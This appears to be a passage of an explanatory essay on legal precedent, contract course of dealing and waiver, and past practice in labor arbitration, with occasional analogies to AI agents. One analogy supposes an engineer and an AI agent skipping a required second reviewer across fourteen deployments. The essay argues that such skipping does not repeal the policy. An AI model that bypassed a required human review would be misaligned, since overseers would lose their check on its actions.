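$$c' \mathrel{\mathcal{H}} c \quad \text{or} \quad (c' = c \text{ and not } c \mathrel{\mathcal{B}} c)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ means "is higher than" and $\mathcal{B}$ means "binds". So a court can overrule the courts below it, and can overrule itself only if its own decisions don't bind it.

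The High Court has to decide a new case, $s^*$. Six earlier cases, numbered in order of date, are all relevant to it:

| Case | Court | Winner | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | Supreme Court | plaintiff | $s_3$ overrules it |
| $s_2$ | below the Supreme Court | plaintiff | binds, but $s_3$ outranks it |
| $s_3$ | Supreme Court | defendant | decides the new case |
| $s_4$ | below the Supreme Court | plaintiff | drops out as *per incuriam* |
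| $s_5$ | County Court | defendant | never binds the High Court |
| $s_6$ | County Court | plaintiff | never binds the High Court |

Cases $s_5$ and $s_6$ drop out on rank, because County Courts bind nobody. All six cases came before the new one, so none drops out on date, but their order matters for the remaining steps. Although $s_1$ was relevant to $s_3$, the Supreme Court decided $s_3$ the other way. In the model, that court may depart from its own decisions, so $s_1$ is overruled. The court in $s_4$ then went against $s_3$, which bound it, so $s_4$ is *per incuriam*. The High Court can use that exception only against its own decisions, so this step works only if $s_4$ is a High Court decision.

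That leaves $s_2$ and $s_3$, which support opposite outcomes. Although $s_3$ came later and from a higher court, it did not overrule $s_2$, because $s_2$ was not relevant to it. Two cases can both be relevant to a third without being relevant to each other, for instance when they concern different issues that the third case combines. So both still bind, and the High Court needs a rule for conflicts. It follows the decision of the highest court and, if that court has decided both ways, the most recent one. Here that is $s_3$, so the defendant wins.

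The plaintiff won four of the six cases, so a reader who followed the majority would get the wrong answer. An agent that retrieves six similar records and follows the most common outcome would make the same mistake.

The status of one case can also depend on a long chain of others. If a decision that appears to overrule a precedent ignored a binding authority, it had no power to overrule anything, and the precedent binds again. If a court went against a precedent that another court had already overruled, its decision stands. The model has to trace each chain back to determine which cases still bind. It may not reach a single answer, because two courts of equal rank, or one court in the same week, may have made opposite decisions. The model then allows either outcome.

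The model simplifies *per incuriam*. In the model, a decision is *per incuriam* whenever the court contradicted a binding precedent without the power to do so, whether the judges never found the precedent or read it and defied it.

The model also lets the Supreme Court overrule itself just by deciding a relevant case the other way. In their 2024 version, Di Florio and colleagues instead treated the court as bound by its own decisions unless a marker on the new case showed that the court had met the conditions for overruling. The marker makes the court's power explicit and prevents an inconsistent decision from accidentally overruling an earlier one. This seems the better design for any store of decisions where inconsistencies are common.

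### Past events and closed cases

When a court overrules a precedent, other courts must decide whether the new rule applies to what people did under the old one. In US federal law it usually does. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that states can't tax the pensions of retired federal employees while exempting those of their own retirees. Federal retirees in Virginia then sought refunds of tax they had paid in earlier years, but Virginia's highest court refused because the ruling was new. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993). It held that once it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, courts must apply that rule in every case still open on direct review, even to events before the decision.

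A new rule may not apply to cases that have already ended. The year after *Ramos*, in *Edwards v. Vannoy* (2021), the Court held that prisoners whose convictions were already final couldn't use the unanimous-jury rule to challenge them in federal court. A prisoner convicted by a vote of ten to two could therefore stay in prison, while another whose appeal was still pending got the benefit of *Ramos*. This distinction keeps finished cases closed, but it can be hard to justify to the prisoner whose conviction was already final.

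The alternative is prospective overruling, in which a court announces a new rule but applies it only to later events. The US Supreme Court lets state courts do this with state law, and it once gave federal courts considerable freedom to do it in civil cases. In 2005 the House of Lords said it might do so in exceptional circumstances. Prospective overruling protects people who relied on the old rule. But it makes the court look like a legislature, and if the new rule doesn't cover the case at hand, the party who persuaded the court to change the law doesn't benefit from the change.

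Overruling a precedent can also unsettle earlier decisions that relied on it. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts had to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told courts to exercise their own judgment, as the Constitutional Law Reporter's *Divided Supreme Court Strikes Down Chevron in Landmark Decision* (2024) explains. By then courts had used *Chevron* for forty years to uphold agency actions. If overruling it had also undone all those holdings, settled questions about pollution, benefits and many other subjects would have reopened at once.

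The Court ended deference to agencies under *Chevron* but left in place earlier holdings that particular agency actions were lawful. Those precedents include the holding in *Chevron* itself, which let a factory treat all its equipment as a single source of air pollution. A court's reliance on *Chevron* is not a sufficient reason to overturn one of these holdings.

*Slaughter* left more uncertainty. Dozens of agencies have protections like the FTC's, which the Congressional Research Service calls legally precarious. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history. It did not decide whether judges of the Tax Court and similar bodies keep theirs. The dissent predicted "chaos" for lower courts and agencies, which must work out which other protections survive.

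### How readers learn that a case has lost its force

An overruled opinion stays in law libraries and databases with its text unchanged. Somebody who reads only *Humphrey's* would conclude that Congress may protect FTC commissioners from being fired without cause. Lawyers therefore check a case in a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing the case and flags any that reject, limit or overrule it. The main citators in the United States are Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite.

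Citators make many mistakes. In *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and BCite for Case Validation Accuracy* (2018), the law librarian Paul Hellyer examined 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of the three services reported that the later case had treated the earlier one negatively. In 85% of the pairs, the services disagreed about whether there was any negative treatment. By Hellyer's reading, KeyCite missed or mislabeled about a quarter of the negative treatments, Shepard's about a third and BCite more than two-thirds. Many of these treatments were criticism or distinguishing rather than overruling, so the figures don't show how often the services miss an overruling. The sample also left out any negative treatment that all three services missed, so the figures may understate their error rates.

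A correct flag can also mislead, because a single red symbol doesn't show which part of a decision the Court overruled. A lawyer who sees a warning on *Chevron* still has to find out that the case is no longer safe to cite for deference to agencies, but that its holding about air pollution stands.

Official guides can also lag behind court decisions. The Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in June 2024. The *Constitution Annotated* updated its articles on agency discretion and judicial deference to reflect the case in March 2026, about 21 months later, according to *Loper Bright Added to Federal Government's "Constitution Annotated"* (2026), a post by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group.

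## How repeated dealings shape and change a contract

A precedent begins with a court's decision, but in contract law, the way two companies do business can gain legal force without one if they have done it for long enough. The fourteen single-reviewer deployments look more like such a course of dealing than like a line of court cases, since nobody had to decide whether one reviewer was enough.

The main American rules are in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that every state has adopted (Louisiana only in part). Section 1-303 covers three kinds of repeated conduct, which differ in whose conduct counts and when it took place (New York's text appears in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade*, 2014).

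### Performance, dealing and usage

A course of performance is conduct under the present contract. Suppose a bakery orders a year's supply of high-protein flour, and the mill sends ordinary flour every week. The mill can rely on these deliveries as a course of performance if they meet four conditions:

- The contract involves repeated occasions for performance. Weekly deliveries do, but the sale of a single oven does not.
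- The bakery knows what it is getting. If the mill labels the sacks "high-protein", a year of wrong deliveries is no evidence of what the bakery was willing to accept.
- The bakery has an opportunity to object. It has none if the test results arrive after it has used the last sack.
- The bakery accepts the flour or acquiesces, which means that it doesn't object.

One delivery doesn't meet the test, although the contracts scholar Allan Farnsworth (1984), in *Unification of Sales Law*, notes that a single occasion may still amount to a waiver. Even many deliveries fall short if another condition fails. For example, fourteen deployments would not meet the test if the people in charge of the review policy never heard about the missing reviewer.

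A course of dealing is conduct under earlier contracts between the same parties that a court can fairly treat as a common basis for understanding what they say and do now. If a mill and a bakery treated "Monday delivery" as Monday or Tuesday in each of the last three years, they probably mean the same thing by it this year.

A usage of trade is a practice that people in a place, vocation or trade follow so regularly that the parties can expect it in their own transaction. It can give ordinary words a surprising meaning. In cases that Farnsworth cites, a "thousand" rabbits meant 1,200, and "minimum 50% protein" included 49.5%. A usage needn't be ancient or universal, but the party who relies on it must prove its existence and scope as facts. That party must also notify the other side before offering the evidence, to prevent unfair surprise.

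Parties to a course of performance know about it because they took part in it, but a company may be bound by a usage of its own trade that it has never heard of. One fabric buyer had to accept a trade association's meaning of "first quality" even though the buyer didn't belong to the association. A usage from outside a company's trade binds the company only if it knew or should have known of the usage.

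Courts use all three kinds of conduct to interpret a contract. They can also use the conduct to add to or qualify the contract's terms, and this second use causes most of the problems.

### When practice and the written terms conflict

Under section 1-303, a court first tries to read the written terms and the parties' conduct as consistent. If it can't reasonably do so, the express terms prevail, followed by course of performance (what the parties did under this contract), course of dealing (what they did under earlier ones), and usage of trade (what others in the trade do). This order runs from what is most specific to the bargain to what is least specific.

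The outcome then depends on what counts as consistent. In 1969 Nanakuli, a paving company in Hawaii, signed a long-term contract to buy asphalt at "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery". In January 1974 Shell raised its price from $44 to $76 a ton. Nanakuli had already used the old price in its bids, and government customers wouldn't let pavers pass on an increase, so it asked Shell to charge the old price for 7,200 tons. Shell refused. A jury awarded Nanakuli $220,800, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reinstated it in *Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company* (1981).

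Nanakuli relied on both a trade usage and a course of performance. On Oahu, crushed-rock suppliers and Chevron, the only other asphalt supplier, routinely charged pavers the old price for work they had already bid on. Shell had done much the same in 1970 and 1971, when it held its old price for four months and then for three. These were Shell's only price increases between the signing of the contract and 1974. When the first increase came up, a Shell official who had negotiated the contract wrote that the company should "bargain" with Nanakuli over when it would take effect. The court took this as a sign that he thought Nanakuli had a right to some protection.

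The posted price would have prevailed if the practice had contradicted it. The Ninth Circuit held that a reasonable jury could find the two consistent, because price protection applied only after an increase and only to work already committed. It was therefore an exception to the written term, whereas a practice of letting the buyer set the price would have negated the term.

The managers who refused Nanakuli's request were new and had the written contract, but they knew nothing of the practice. They wanted written proof of it but found no files from before 1972, because Shell had reorganized its departments. They never asked Shell's representative in Hawaii, who had dealt with Nanakuli the whole time. An agent is in a similar position when it can read a company's policy but has no account of how people apply it.

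Ten years earlier, the Fourth Circuit had given practice even more weight in *Columbia Nitrogen Corporation v. Royster Company* (1971). Columbia agreed to buy at least 31,000 tons of phosphate a year from Royster for three years at a stated price. The market price then collapsed, and Columbia ordered less than a tenth of what Royster was due to ship in the first year. Columbia offered testimony that fertilizer companies treat prices and quantities as projections and adjust them to the market. It also pointed to the previous six years, when Royster had bought from Columbia, repeatedly departed from the agreed amounts or prices, and four times taken nothing. The trial judge excluded this evidence, and Royster won $750,000.

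The Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial on the contract claim. It reasoned that the contract didn't cover falling prices, so past dealings and trade usage could fill the gap. A standard clause stating that the document contained all the terms didn't exclude this evidence, because the clause didn't mention it. The court decided only that the evidence was admissible, not that Columbia was right.

This decision is harder to defend than the one about asphalt, because a minimum means little if the buyer can ignore it whenever the price falls. One critic, whom the Ninth Circuit quotes with approval, thought the court in the phosphate case should have checked whether the earlier contracts were comparable. The phosphate contract had followed long negotiations and covered three years, so the way the industry treated short or standard orders might have been a poor guide to it.

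Other courts have been stricter. A federal court in Georgia refused to consider a similar usage because a reading that lets one side abandon the agreed quantities is "patently unreasonable". A New York court refused to add "with cause" to a clause that let either side end a gas station franchise on 90 days' notice. Farnsworth observes that the New York court and the Fourth Circuit both tested whether the practice was consistent with the contract, but applied that test inconsistently. The order of priority therefore settles less than it seems to, because a court uses it only after finding a conflict.

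The United Nations convention on international sales contracts (CISG) has a shorter rule. Article 9 binds the parties to usages they have agreed to and practices they have established between themselves. Unless they agree otherwise, it also binds them to a usage that they knew or ought to have known, if that usage is widely known and regularly observed in their trade internationally. The article doesn't separate conduct under the present contract from earlier dealings, and it sets no order of priority. Its test for usages is narrower than the Code's in one respect. A custom among pavers on Oahu would probably not qualify as widely known in international trade, although Shell's own conduct in 1970 and 1971 might have established a practice between the parties.

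### How conduct changes a term

Besides helping courts interpret a contract, conduct can affect a term whose meaning nobody disputes. Under section 1-303(f), a course of performance may show that the parties modified a term inconsistent with it, or that one of them waived that term. For sales of goods, the consequences depend on section 2-209, which the New York State Senate's *Modification, Rescission and Waiver* (2025) reproduces.

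A modification is a new agreement about a contract term. Neither side has to give anything in return for it, but both must act in good faith. According to the official comments, which the Hawaii State Legislature publishes as *Comments to Official Text*, a change extorted without a legitimate commercial reason is ineffective. Once the parties have modified a term, neither can restore the old one without the other's agreement.

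With a waiver, one party gives up a right without changing the contract. That party can retract the waiver for future performance if the other party receives reasonable notification that strict performance will be required again. The retraction fails if it would be unjust because the other party has materially changed its position in reliance on the waiver.

The same conduct may therefore have very different consequences depending on how a court classifies it. Shell argued that it had merely waived its posted price in 1970 and 1971. A waiver would have left it free to charge the posted price in 1974 if it had given proper notice. In November 1970 it had sent its Hawaiian customers a letter announcing an end to price guarantees. But the Ninth Circuit pointed out that if price protection was part of the 1969 agreement, Shell had no right to end it alone.

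The Code's official comments favor waiver in doubtful cases where it is needed to keep contracts flexible or to prevent surprise. This seems sensible, because a party that has made two concessions can then stop making them. In Shell's case, the court let the jury decide whether there was any real doubt.

### Six late deliveries

Suppose a manufacturer orders custom metal parts for delivery on the first of each month from January to December. The seller delivers each of the first six batches ten days late. The purchasing department sees each delivery date, and the manufacturer uses the parts and pays without complaint. In June, the manufacturer decides it needs the parts on time.

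If the buyer refuses the July batch on 11 July, it may be in breach of contract, because it has probably waived punctual delivery and hasn't retracted the waiver. It should instead tell the seller from which batch it will insist on delivery on the first of the month. Section 2-209 doesn't set a notice period. If the seller receives the message on 15 June and needs four weeks to make a batch, it can't reasonably meet the July date, but it can meet the August one.

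| Date | What happens | Does the original delivery date apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January to 11 June | Six late batches arrive, and the manufacturer accepts them | No, because it has waived the date |
| 15 June | The seller receives notice that the manufacturer will insist on punctuality from August | Not yet |
| 11 July | The July batch arrives | No |
| 1 August | The August batch is due | Yes |

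The notice applies only to future batches, so the manufacturer can't claim damages for the six late ones. But the waiver probably covers only the kind of delay the manufacturer accepted. If the July batch arrived six weeks late, the seller would struggle to justify that by pointing to six delays of ten days.

The answer may change if the seller relied on the waiver. Suppose that in April, after three late batches, the seller replaced its express freight service with a slower one that it can't leave until December. If it switched because the manufacturer seemed not to mind the delays, a court could find it unjust to restore the original date in August. The later date might then apply for the rest of the contract. The manufacturer might avoid that result by offering to pay for faster freight, since the retraction would no longer hurt the seller. If the seller would have switched anyway, it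 didn't rely on the waiver, and the original date applies from August.

If the manufacturer had objected to each late batch while keeping the parts, the seller would have no course of performance to rely on. The law firm Benesch advises buyers to object to every violation in this way and to reserve their rights in writing (*Course of Performance as Contract Amendment or Waiver*, 2026). If the two companies had instead agreed in June to move the delivery date to the eleventh, that would be a modification, and the manufacturer could not undo it on its own by giving notice.

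### Clauses that forbid unwritten changes

Many contracts include a no-oral-modification clause, which allows changes only in a signed writing and is meant to prevent changes by conduct as well. Section 2-209 makes such clauses enforceable, and since June 2026 New York's version has also allowed clauses that permit changes in other signed records. But under the same section, an attempted change that fails for lack of a writing "can operate as a waiver". Treating every informal change as a waiver would make the clause almost useless, while treating none as a waiver would let a buyer encourage a seller to ignore a deadline for a year and then sue the seller for being late.

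Two judges disagreed about this in the Seventh Circuit's *Wisconsin Knife Works v. National Metal Crafters* (1986). Wisconsin Knife Works ordered more than 281,000 metal pieces for making drill bits, on forms with a no-oral-modification clause. National Metal Crafters missed the October and November 1981 delivery dates, but the buyer kept accepting pieces and placed new orders, which it later withdrew. In January 1983, with 144,000 pieces delivered, the buyer ended the contract and sued over the delay. The jury found that the parties had modified the delivery dates.

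All the judges agreed that the clause ruled out a modification. Judge Posner, writing for the majority, held that the buyer's conduct could still amount to a waiver, but only if the seller had relied on it. Without that requirement, a party could escape a written deadline by testifying that somebody had told it not to worry. A seller that spent money because of the supposed assurance is more credible, although Posner admitted that it might spend the money to build a case. He sent the case back to the trial court because the jury hadn't considered reliance, but said it might not need a new trial.

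Judge Easterbrook replied in dissent that a waiver has always meant intentionally giving up a known right, whether or not anybody relies on it. The statute mentions reliance only as a reason a party can't retract a waiver. If every waiver required reliance, that provision would have almost no effect. Posner answered that the provision would still cover a signed waiver that the other side had not yet relied on. Easterbrook objected that a signed waiver is already a valid modification, so the buyer couldn't retract it.

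Easterbrook also thought the evidence allowed three accounts of the late deliveries. The buyer might have insisted on its rights all along and accepted late goods only to limit its losses. It might have waived the dates and then lost patience. Or the two companies might have replaced their original bargain with a looser joint project. The writing clause excluded the last account, and the jury had rejected the first. That left waiver, which excused the delays up to January 1983 but didn't oblige the buyer to keep accepting them.

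In the metal-parts example, the two approaches would give different results if the contract had a writing clause and the seller had not relied on the manufacturer's tolerance. The manufacturer could claim damages for all six late batches under Posner's approach, but could only insist on punctuality in future under Easterbrook's. Easterbrook expected such cases to be rare, because a seller that makes custom goods nearly always relies on the buyer's apparent consent.

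Easterbrook's reading seems better for repeated conduct. Posner worried about invented conversations, but six delivery receipts and six payments are hard to invent. Easterbrook suggested that courts could distrust oral waivers and still accept waivers by course of performance.

English law is stricter about unwritten changes. In the UK Supreme Court's *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018), Rock owed more than £12,000 in fees for office space run by MWB. Their contract required any variation to be in writing and signed by both parties. Rock's director phoned an MWB credit controller and proposed a new payment schedule. The trial judge found that the credit controller agreed and appeared to have the authority to do so. Her boss rejected the schedule, and MWB locked Rock out.

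The traditional objection to such clauses is that people who make a contract can always make another, so if they agree to a change over the phone, they must also have agreed to drop the clause. The Court of Appeal accepted this argument, but the Supreme Court rejected it. Lord Sumption, joined by three of the other four justices, wrote that the parties were more likely to have forgotten the clause than to have decided to drop it. He also thought that businesses had good reasons for these clauses. They prevent people from undermining written agreements with claims about a conversation, avoid disputes over what the new terms were, and help a company control which employees can agree to changes, a problem illustrated by the phone call to the credit controller.

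Lord Sumption left an exception for estoppel, a doctrine that stops people from going back on words or conduct that others have relied on. The person relying on the change must show words or conduct that clearly represented it as valid despite the missing formalities, and the informal promise alone is not enough. Rock had done too little in reliance on the new schedule. Under a similar rule in Article 29 of the CISG, a party's conduct may prevent it from invoking the clause to the extent that the other side relied on that conduct. Both rules are closer to Posner's position than to Easterbrook's. But *Rock* concerned one disputed phone call, so it offers little guidance on how the court would treat a year of openly accepted late payments.

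American contracts often include a no-waiver clause, under which a party doesn't give up a right by failing to enforce it. Courts don't always apply these clauses as written. In a 2025 Delaware case that Benesch describes, members of a company knew for a long time that another member hadn't paid in the capital he owed, but they never demanded it. The court held that by waiting so long, they had waived both the breach and the no-waiver clause.

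More specific wording seems to work better. A federal court in New York enforced a clause saying that no course of performance, course of dealing or usage of trade could explain or modify the agreement's terms. Another enforced a clause saying that letting a contractor continue after the completion date did not waive the customer's rights. Benesch recommends naming the conduct, for instance by writing that accepting a late delivery doesn't change the delivery requirements.

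### Whether merchants mean their practices to bind

These rules assume that judges can find out what merchants do and that merchants want courts to hold them to it. The law professor Lisa Bernstein has challenged both assumptions. In two studies from the 1990s, she examined trades that had their own rules and tribunals.

One study covered the hay, grain, textile and silk trades in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when their associations tried to write down common customs. Merchants often disagreed about what the customs were or followed different ones in different places. The other study covered arbitration in the grain and feed trade, where merchants decide disputes. These arbitrators mostly applied the written contract and their trade association's rules, and they were reluctant to let custom override either.

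Bernstein's explanation is that merchants treat each other differently once their relationship has broken down. A buyer may accept a late shipment from a supplier it wants to keep, but still expect the written deadline to apply in a dispute. As Gillette (2004) summarizes her view, merchants follow customs as a sign of cooperation but prefer courts to interpret their contracts strictly. If courts treat this tolerance as a change to the contract, a careful buyer will become less tolerant or, as Benesch advises, protest every late delivery.

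Bernstein (2015), in *Custom in the Courts*, examined the trade-usage cases that courts decided under the Code from 1970 to 2007. She concluded that supporters of the Code's approach rely on highly questionable factual assumptions when they say that it saves companies the expense of writing everything down without leading courts into too many mistakes. Companies often tried to prove a usage through their own employees' testimony, with little independent evidence of what other firms did. However, court cases are a skewed sample, because companies have little reason to litigate over a usage that everybody accepts.

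According to Gillette, defenders of the Code reply that customs matter in many kinds of business, and that Bernstein has shown at most that relying on them works badly under some conditions. The rules on waiver also answer part of her objection. A buyer that has tolerated late deliveries can usually insist on punctuality again after giving notice, but it may still lose its claim for the earlier delays.

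The fertilizer and asphalt cases suggest where her criticism applies. Nanakuli had documents, witnesses from two rock suppliers and a sworn statement from a Chevron manager, all about a small market in which suppliers took a paver's word for how much work it had bid on. Even someone who doubts most claims of trade usage could accept Nanakuli's. Columbia's evidence about its dealings with Royster was more ambiguous. Columbia may not have held Royster to its nitrogen orders because both companies regarded the quantities as estimates, or because it didn't want to lose a major customer. The sales figures fit either explanation, and only evidence of what the companies said or wrote at the time could show which is right.

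## Past practice in labor arbitration

An employer and a union usually have to keep dealing with each other, whereas a mill and a bakery can each find another trading partner after a dispute. The employer and union's main contract is the collective agreement, which covers pay, hours, discipline and much else, often for several years. If the union thinks the employer has broken the agreement, it can file a formal complaint, called a grievance. An arbitrator decides any grievance the two sides can't settle.

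In *United Steelworkers v. Warrior & Gulf Navigation Co.* (1960), the US Supreme Court wrote that the past practices of the industry and the shop are "equally a part of the collective bargaining agreement although not expressed in it". Arbitrators have never applied this literally, which would make every settled habit of a factory a contract term. The best-known account of the limits they apply is Mittenthal's *Past Practice and the Administration of Collective Bargaining Agreements*, a paper he gave to fellow arbitrators in 1961.

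Mittenthal gives two reasons for arbitrators to consider past practice. Negotiators can't foresee every problem, and with a strike deadline approaching they often choose vague words and leave the argument for later. An arbitrator who follows what the two sides have done also keeps his own opinions out of the decision, so the loser is more likely to accept it.

### Mittenthal's tests

Mittenthal defines a practice as the understood and accepted way of doing things over an extended period. The conduct must be clear and consistent, so there is no practice if supervisors have refused a request as often as they have granted it. It must also have gone on long enough, and happened often enough, for a pattern to emerge. One or two occasions are too few, but he thinks no formula can set the number required.

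Employees and supervisors must both know of the conduct and regard it as the correct way to handle the situation. Long acquiescence can show that they do, while constant complaints suggest they don't. Sylvester Garrett, a steel industry arbitrator, explained that the two sides needn't have agreed to the conduct, but the people involved must see it as the normal and proper response.

Those circumstances also limit where a practice applies. A way of assigning work that developed to meet the needs of the night shift doesn't automatically apply to the day shift. In a harder example, the employees of one department have always done a certain job at overtime rates, but only when the plant was on a 40-hour week. When business falls off, the plant goes to a 32-hour week, and the employer shares the job among several departments so that more people get 36 hours. The union argues that the job belongs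 to the department, and the employer argues that the practice covered only overtime. Mittenthal would side with the employer unless the evidence showed that the practice was meant to reserve the job for that department.

He also separates a practice from its side effects. Suppose a plant has two crews of electricians and always gives overtime to whichever crew is already on the job. Over the years, each crew happens to get about the same amount. The practice is to let the crew on the job finish it, not to share overtime equally. An agent that condensed the overtime records into a rule could easily get this wrong, because the records would show a nearly equal split.

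Mittenthal's last consideration is mutuality, meaning whether the practice came from a joint understanding or from the employer's own choice. He says only that it may affect a practice's significance, but the hardest cases depend on it.

In his experience, the side that relies on a disputed practice often fails to prove it. Witnesses remember the occasions that help their own side, and few plants keep long-term records of who did what. An agent, by contrast, may have a complete log of what it did, but the log seldom shows whether anyone in charge knew of the conduct and thought it correct.

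### Four uses of a practice

Arbitrators widely accept two of the four uses of past practice that Mittenthal describes, one of which is to clarify ambiguous words. Suppose an agreement provides overtime pay for "any work over eight hours in a day". An employee who usually starts at 8 a.m. works from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on Monday and, at his supervisor's request, from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. on Tuesday. If "day" means a calendar day, he worked eight hours on each and gets no overtime. If it means the 24 hours from his usual starting time, his first two hours on Tuesday count toward Monday, and the employer owes him two hours of overtime. Either reading is possible, so the arbitrator asks how the plant has paid people in this situation before.

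The other accepted use of past practice is to give content to general words such as "just cause", the usual standard for discipline. Suppose an employer has always punished fighting with a suspension of two to five weeks, but then dismisses a new employee who started a fight for no reason. The earlier offenders all had long service, so the employer's reason for being lenient with them doesn't apply to him. Mittenthal would therefore allow the dismissal, by reasoning that a court would call distinguishing.

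Arbitrators disagree about whether a practice can alter words that seem clear. The standard example, from the arbitrator Benjamin Aaron, is an imaginary agreement under which seniority governs "in the following situations only: promotions, downgrading, layoffs, and transfers". For five years the employer has also assigned overtime by seniority, and then it suddenly stops. Although the word "only" seems to decide the case for the employer, Aaron thought the union should win if the negotiators had never considered overtime, or had copied the clause from another agreement without discussing it. Mittenthal saw much merit in this, but he would require evidence strong enough to show that both sides had in effect agreed to change the contract. That agreement would then bind them, with the practice serving as proof of it.

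A year later, Wallen objected in *The Silent Contract vs. Express Provisions* that the leaders of a company or union need clear words to correct what their subordinates do. The people who negotiate an agreement are usually far from the shop floor. If a foreman can amend the agreement by ignoring it, it no longer binds the foreman. Wallen would accept such an amendment only if people with the power to make the contract had known of the conduct and approved it.

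The economist John Hogan, in a published reply to Mittenthal, worried that employers and unions would become more rigid if they could lose a right by not enforcing it. They often leave a right unenforced to keep the peace or to save the cost of a grievance. Bernstein later had much the same worry about merchants.

Wallen's objection seems especially strong for a rule meant to check the people who have to follow it. If an engineer and an agent could repeal the two-reviewer policy by skipping the second review, the policy would restrain neither of them. Most arbitrators now appear to agree with Wallen. According to Mittenthal's *The Ever-Present Past* (1994), clear words now ordinarily prevail over a conflicting practice, even one that both sides accepted.

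Finally, arbitrators may treat a practice as a separate condition of employment that the employer must continue even though the agreement doesn't mention it. They have protected paid lunch periods, free milk and cheap home electricity in this way. Employers reply that they keep every right they haven't bargained away. The more common view among arbitrators in 1961 was that negotiators know how the plant works and assume it will keep working that way unless somebody objects.

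Harry Shulman, who decided grievances between Ford and the United Automobile Workers, doubted that negotiators generally assume existing practices will continue when the agreement doesn't mention them. He guessed that many agreements would not be signed if the union demanded a clause preserving all existing practices, or if the employer demanded one that let it change any of them. His doubt is reasonable, since negotiators may leave a subject out because raising it would prevent a deal, and their silence is then poor evidence that they agreed on it.

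### Binding practices and convenient methods

Arbitrators who accept this last use still need to limit it, because nobody thinks a company that has painted its walls in pastel colors for years must keep doing so. Some arbitrators enforced only practices about "major" conditions of employment. Others enforced practices about employee benefits but not those about basic management functions. Mittenthal rejected both tests because an arbitrator could choose the result first and the label afterwards. A five-person crew, for example, is both a way of organizing work and a benefit to the fifth employee.

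He preferred the test from Shulman's 1952 decision at Ford. A practice that rests on mutual agreement binds because of that agreement, not because of its age, and only mutual agreement can change it. Other practices arise by chance, or because managers found a method convenient at the time. Shulman called these "merely present ways, not prescribed ways, of doing things" and let management change them as freely as it had chosen them. Otherwise, he argued, the two sides could spend great effort negotiating the details of an agreement while unknowingly committing themselves to something more important.

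Employers and unions have seldom discussed a practice, so arbitrators have to infer agreement from long acquiescence. They do this more readily for some subjects than for others. Mittenthal supposed in 1994 that arbitrators would infer agreement to a long-standing paid lunch period but not to an 8 a.m. start, and that they would seriously disagree about a Thanksgiving turkey.

The cases on paid wash-up time that Wallen collected show what evidence persuades them. In one, employees who worked with lamp black, a fine soot, had stopped work 30 minutes early for 17 years. The company tried to cut this to 20 minutes, on the ground that nothing in the agreement authorized early quitting. It lost, partly because supervisors had made employees who took longer keep to the half hour. By enforcing the limit, they had treated the half hour as a rule and not as a favor. Other wash-up cases came out differently:

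| What happened | Could the company stop it? |
|---|---|
| Some men in one department washed up on company time now and then, despite a rule that supervisors occasionally enforced | Yes, because there was no consistent practice |
| Supervisors kept trying to stop employees from washing up early, mostly without success | Yes, because the supervisors never accepted it |
| A company introduced wash-up time because of toxic substances, then reduced the exposure and enlarged the washrooms | Yes, because the reason for it had changed |
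| Faster production meant that men had to stay until the end of the shift, but for years supervisors still let them leave early if they cleared their tables | No, because the supervisors had accepted a new version of the practice |

Unless the agreement has a clause preserving past practices, arbitrators generally let an employer cut a crew from five workers to four if the four still have a reasonable workload. According to Wallen, this is because arbitrators will infer a promise about a perquisite but not about the balance of workers and work, which they regard as central to a manager's job. In the steel industry, where agreements preserved "local working conditions", arbitrators protected crew sizes as well.

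An employer can also commit itself by how it responds to a complaint. Bethlehem Steel once planned to send scrap work to an outside contractor, and the union protested. The company signed nothing, but it bought equipment, gave the work to its own employees and told the union what it had done. Three years later, the arbitrator held that the local working conditions clause prevented the company from sending the work out. The company's response to the union mattered more than the three years of practice, and the arbitrator said that a long habit of using its own employees wouldn't always have bound the company.

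### How a practice ends

The employer and the union can end a practice by agreement at any time. While their contract is in force, the employer can also stop following a practice if the conditions that gave rise to it no longer exist. Mittenthal imagines crane operators who handle very hot materials and get regular breaks. The employer installs air conditioning in one cab and cancels that operator's breaks. If the breaks were given as relief from the heat, the employer may cancel them. If they were given because the work demands concentration, the operator keeps them. An arbitrator would need a record of the reason for the breaks, as well as the breaks themselves, to decide the case.

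The steel agreements made this rule more exact. To change a practice, the employer had to show that it had changed the basis for the practice and that this reasonably led to the change in the practice. For example, it could reduce a five-man crew to four if new equipment had substantially reduced the crew's workload. It could not do so just to save money or because it discovered that four men had been enough all along. An employer that improved its equipment but kept the old crew might create a new practice of using five. The rule gave workers security, but it also meant that a supervisor's mistaken estimate could bind the company for the rest of the agreement.

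How an employer can end a past practice when the agreement comes up for renewal depends on what the practice does. If it is a separate condition, such as paid wash-up time, the employer can tell the union during negotiations that it no longer consents to it, and the union must then get wash-up time into the new agreement or lose it. Objecting does not end a practice that gives an ambiguous word its meaning. If practice has settled that "day" means 24 hours from the start of the shift, the word keeps that meaning in the new agreement unless the employer gets the wording changed or the union agrees to drop the practice.

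The rule for separate conditions treats silence at renewal as consent. The lawyer Alex Elson questioned that assumption in another reply to Mittenthal. Union officials may not know what a foreman in one department has been doing, or they may know and say nothing because asking for a change could require them to make a concession elsewhere.

### What Mittenthal revised in 1994

When Mittenthal returned to the subject, he thought most of his analysis still held but practice mattered much less. Agreements had grown from 30 pages to 100, or from 50 to 200, partly because employers and unions had written their old practices down. Employers had also bargained for clauses to stop arbitrators from inferring new obligations. Under one such clause, at General Electric, the only restrictions on either side were those in the agreement, and Mittenthal thought an unwritten ten-minute wash-up period could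 not survive it. An auto-parts maker and its union abolished every practice not written into their agreement. In the ten years before he wrote, many employers had negotiated their way out of old practices to cut costs.

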